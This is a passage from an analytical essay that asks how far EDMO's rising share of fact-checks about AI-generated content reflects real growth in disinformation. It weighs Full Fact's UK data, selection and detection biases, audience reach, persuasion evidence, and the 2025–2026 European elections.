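EDMO's figures support the claim about use fairly well. They contain almost no information about the total amount of disinformation, its audience or its effect on what people believe. There is little evidence on those points from other sources either.

### A British count that also rose

The best check on EDMO's trend comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity whose articles fall outside EDMO's count for the EU and Norway. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, searched Full Fact's website for articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI. They added some from the charity's internal records and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 112 articles. Fact checks of confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of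 all those Full Fact published in that period. The same method would have given 8% a year earlier.

The share tripled at an organisation outside EDMO's count, so EDMO's rise is unlikely to be due only to changes in which organisations answer its questionnaire.

The two levels are harder to compare. EDMO's share over the same 15 months was below 15%, because the pooled share for the months with published counts was 14.9% and the other months were lower. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two organisations count as AI content. Only 33 of the 112 Full Fact articles said unequivocally that AI was involved, and 13 more said it was "almost certainly" involved or used similar words. The rest called AI involvement very likely, likely or possible, or didn't assess its likelihood.

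If 112 articles are 24% of Full Fact's output, 46 are about 10% and 33 are about 7%, so the AI share of the same output depends on how sure the fact-checker has to be. If EDMO's members had gradually moved from a strict reading to a loose one, the AI share would have risen a lot without any change in the content.

### Which fakes fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers can't check everything. According to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, Full Fact considers whether a claim concerns a public debate, could harm people or is spreading widely, and whether checking it would make an educational case study of how disinformation works. A vivid AI image can make a good case study even if hardly anyone believed it, so choosing claims this way probably raises the AI share. EDMO doesn't estimate by how much.

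Platform money also influences which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Under Meta's Third-Party Fact Checking programme, fact-checkers rate content on Meta's platforms, and Meta directs users to their articles. Full Fact's selection includes claims that users have flagged on Facebook and Instagram, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore leans towards Meta's platforms. Those platforms are full of pictures and videos, so the programme probably also raises the share of fact-checks that involve AI-generated content.

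The AI share could fall because a platform stopped paying for fact-checks, even if the falsehoods in circulation stayed the same. In a hypothetical month, 500 of 1,500 articles come from a platform's programme, and 30% of them concern AI content, compared with 12% of the other 1,000. The AI share is then 270 of 1,500, or 18%. If the platform stopped paying and those 500 articles disappeared, the share would drop to 12%. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US programme, and Full Fact has described the long-term future of Meta's programme in the UK as uncertain. EDMO doesn't publish how many of its articles come from such programmes.

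### Which fakes fact-checkers miss

Fakes that fool the fact-checkers lower the AI share. In 68 of Full Fact's 112 cases, the evidence for AI included a glitch, such as an Iranian soldier with three hands. Fact-checkers now find such mistakes less often than they did three years ago. Audio is especially difficult to judge, because experts often can't reach a firm conclusion and a skilled human mimic may have made the recording. Fact-checkers also drop some investigations that prove inconclusive, so they may never publish an article about a very good fake.

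Part of the rise in the AI share may be due to better detection. In 2023 Google introduced SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark into images and video from its AI tools, and OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. Of the 112 cases, 13 had a watermark that only SynthID could reveal. If Full Fact had missed all 13, its AI share would have been about 21% instead of 24%. But Canetta told the EESC that detection tools "are not always reliable" and that bad actors are usually a step ahead.

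The biggest gap is probably written text. Only two of Full Fact's 112 cases featured text from a chatbot. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate corrects for AI detectors' errors.

AI text can be accurate, so the amount of AI text doesn't measure disinformation. Even reputable newspapers publish some. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged 3.4% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* as AI in 2025, up from 0.1% in 2022. A fact-checker testing a written claim has little reason to ask whether a chatbot wrote it, because that doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

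A small amount of undetected AI-written text would change the figures noticeably. In October 2026, 18% of EDMO's articles were about AI content. If one in ten of the other articles dealt with a text that a chatbot had written, the AI share would have been 26%.

The AI share is a rough guide to the true level because it has errors in both directions. The trend is more trustworthy, and most of the rise is probably real. If the true share had been 15% all along and only labelling and detection had improved, fact-checkers in March 2023 would have failed to label more than two thirds of the AI content they were writing about. That is hard to believe, especially since AI images had more obvious faults then than they do now.

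### More disinformation, or the same amount made differently?

A higher AI share doesn't mean there is more disinformation, because the number of articles depends on how much time the fact-checkers have. Even if the amount of false content had doubled since March 2023, EDMO's average of about 44 articles per respondent could easily have stayed the same.

The next table uses invented numbers. Fact-checkers write 500 articles a month and choose evenly from all the falsehoods in circulation.

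| Scenario | Falsehoods made without AI | Falsehoods made with AI | Total | AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 (10%) |
| AI replaces older methods | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 (20%) |
| AI adds to older methods | 900 | 225 | 1,125 | 100 (20%) |
| Everything grows, AI fastest | 1,800 | 450 | 2,250 | 100 (20%) |

The AI share doubles from the starting point in every scenario, but the total stays level in one and more than doubles in another. EDMO's figures can't show which scenario is happening.

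There are good reasons to expect AI-generated images to replace some other kinds of visual disinformation. Someone who wants a dramatic picture of a flood can reuse an old photograph, edit one or generate a new one. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) observed in *AMMeBa*, a Google-led survey of media-based misinformation, that misinformation had readily adapted as online information came to include more images and video. A switch to generated images looks like a similar adaptation.

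A single fake can also mix old and new methods. *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) reviews EDMO's monitoring of the spring 2026 elections in Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta. Much of the manipulative content in Hungary consisted of "cheapfakes", which combined real footage with false subtitles, altered sound, synthetic images or deceptive editing. In the Videogate affair in Cyprus, people mostly cut and reordered authentic footage, and laid synthetic audio over it. A misleading edit that would have counted as ordinary disinformation in 2022 may count as AI content if someone adds a synthetic voice.

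Other evidence suggests that AI adds to the total amount of disinformation. Thirty of Full Fact's 112 cases claimed that the British government was introducing new charges or restricting personal freedoms. Many used an imitation of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to announce a measure such as a tax on Christmas decorations. The fake announcements had an almost identical structure, which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues take as a sign of an organised or copycat operation. With a template and a voice generator, each new fake needs little more than a new script. That very likely leads to more fakes, although some may have replaced written hoaxes about the same taxes and fines.

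AI has probably replaced some older fakes and added new ones, in unknown proportions. The fivefold rise in AI articles doesn't mean that anything else rose fivefold.

### How many people see it?

A count that ignores audience size can miss large differences in reach, as Full Fact's cases show. Of the 112 pieces of content, 22 had at least a million views. An AI image of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey had more than 11 million views on X, while other items had only a few thousand.

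A low view count can understate how many people a fake reaches. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views online, but far more people must have heard of it, because it came up in the media and at Prime Minister's Questions in parliament.

The Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 is an example of a small amount of AI content reaching a large audience. EUobserver's *AI-driven digital manipulation 'tested' Dutch election integrity, researchers warn* reports that one Facebook page that posted political AI content had 74 million views between June and October. The page was called "We will not press charges against Geert Wilders", a reference to the Dutch far-right leader. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so many of those views must have been repeats or have come from abroad.

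The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising the same research, notes that the volume of AI content was relatively low. Some deepfake posts still got 23 times as much engagement as standard political content. The number of fakes can therefore be a poor guide to their reach, although comparing the most successful deepfakes with ordinary posts doesn't show that AI content usually does better.

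Outsiders can't easily build a better measure, because platforms restrict access to their data. Meta's Content Library, a research tool, leaves out pages with fewer than 15,000 followers and profiles with fewer than 25,000. During the Bulgarian election, EDMO's hub BROD found 291 election posts from 210 sources that fell below those limits. The posts had more than 12 million views in total, according to Cesarini.

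Exposure to AI disinformation has very likely grown since 2023, given how much easier AI content is to make. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues go further and write that more people in the UK see more AI disinformation than ever before. That is plausible, but the view counts for their 112 cases don't establish it, because there is no matching set of cases from an earlier period.

### Does cheaper production matter?

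EDMO and its critics disagree mainly about what limits disinformation. EDMO emphasises production, pointing to how quickly and cheaply convincing AI fakes can be made. Canetta adds that many social media users are increasingly unable to tell AI content from real content, and that checking all false content may one day become impossible.

Sceptics answer that false content was already plentiful. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalised are all overblown. In their view, demand for false content matters more than supply, and older methods already work well enough. In *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that generative AI makes falsehoods cheaper to create but not to distribute, and that distribution is the difficult part of an influence operation.

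In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. This is useful evidence about 2024 but weaker evidence about 2026, because EDMO's AI share was no higher than about 10% until mid-2025, and both the tools and their use have changed a lot since then.

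The share of fact-checking articles that deal with AI fakes is rising in EDMO's count, but this doesn't refute the sceptics. Their argument is about the effect of those fakes, and it could be right even if the share reached half.

Some of the best recent support for the sceptics comes from EDMO's own network. AI played only a minor direct role in Bulgaria's campaign, apart from a smear against a woman journalist. But BROD detected nearly 49,000 posts across 42 coordinated channels on Telegram, where the number of posts rose by 75% between February and March. Cesarini concludes that in all four elections "coordinated amplification substituted for persuasive content on its own merits". This conclusion is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, although Cesarini also calls AI one of the defining features of the four campaigns.

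False claims also continue to spread without AI. In December 2025, when the AI share reached a new record, EDMO highlighted four significant false stories from individual countries. They included claims that Ukrainian refugees and mass immigration had brought HIV back to Estonia and that foreigners have no right to assemble in Germany. EDMO doesn't link any of the four to AI, and claims like these can be spread in a single sentence.

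The sceptics separate production from distribution, but making videos cheaply can also help them spread. In Hungary, researchers found hundreds of TikTok accounts with high reach, all created in March 2026, on which AI personas attacked the opposition party Tisza. One was an avatar of the party's leader, Péter Magyar, supposedly under the influence of a truth serum. Running that many accounts takes a steady supply of videos, which AI makes cheap to produce. Platforms recommend the videos that hold people's attention, so someone who can make videos cheaply can try many versions until one spreads. The Dutch page's 74 million views also suggest that distribution isn't always much of an obstacle.

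### Does it change what people believe?

Evidence on persuasion is the most limited. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed each of their 112 cases for its potential to cause real harm, such as violence, fraud or damage to health, and found it in 46. The other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. More than half of the items with at least a million views were among these 66, often because the subject didn't matter much or viewers couldn't act on what they believed.

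These are judgements about what could happen, based on similar past falsehoods. The researchers say they could not assess how far the fakes changed attitudes or behaviour. They think the repeated fake Starmer announcements met the conditions for such an effect, because the announcements reached people who already distrusted the government. But these people may also have been the least likely to need persuading.

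The effect of false content also depends on its purpose. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertaining subjects than the others. Falsely believing that a dog saved a child from a falling television, for example, probably won't change how someone votes.

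AI may be more persuasive in text than in pictures. The study of American newspapers cites two 2025 papers, by Salvi and colleagues and by Schoenegger and colleagues, as evidence that language models are often more persuasive than humans. If so, some of AI's strongest effects could come from the written material that EDMO's count is most likely to miss. The AI share could then fall while AI's influence on opinion grew.

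Election results don't show how much AI-generated disinformation affects voters either. Networks aligned with Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, spread most of the AI-generated content that researchers found in Hungary, and Orbán lost. His loss is evidence against the idea that a large amount of AI content can decide an election by itself. But the content may still have changed some votes, and Orbán might have lost by more without it.
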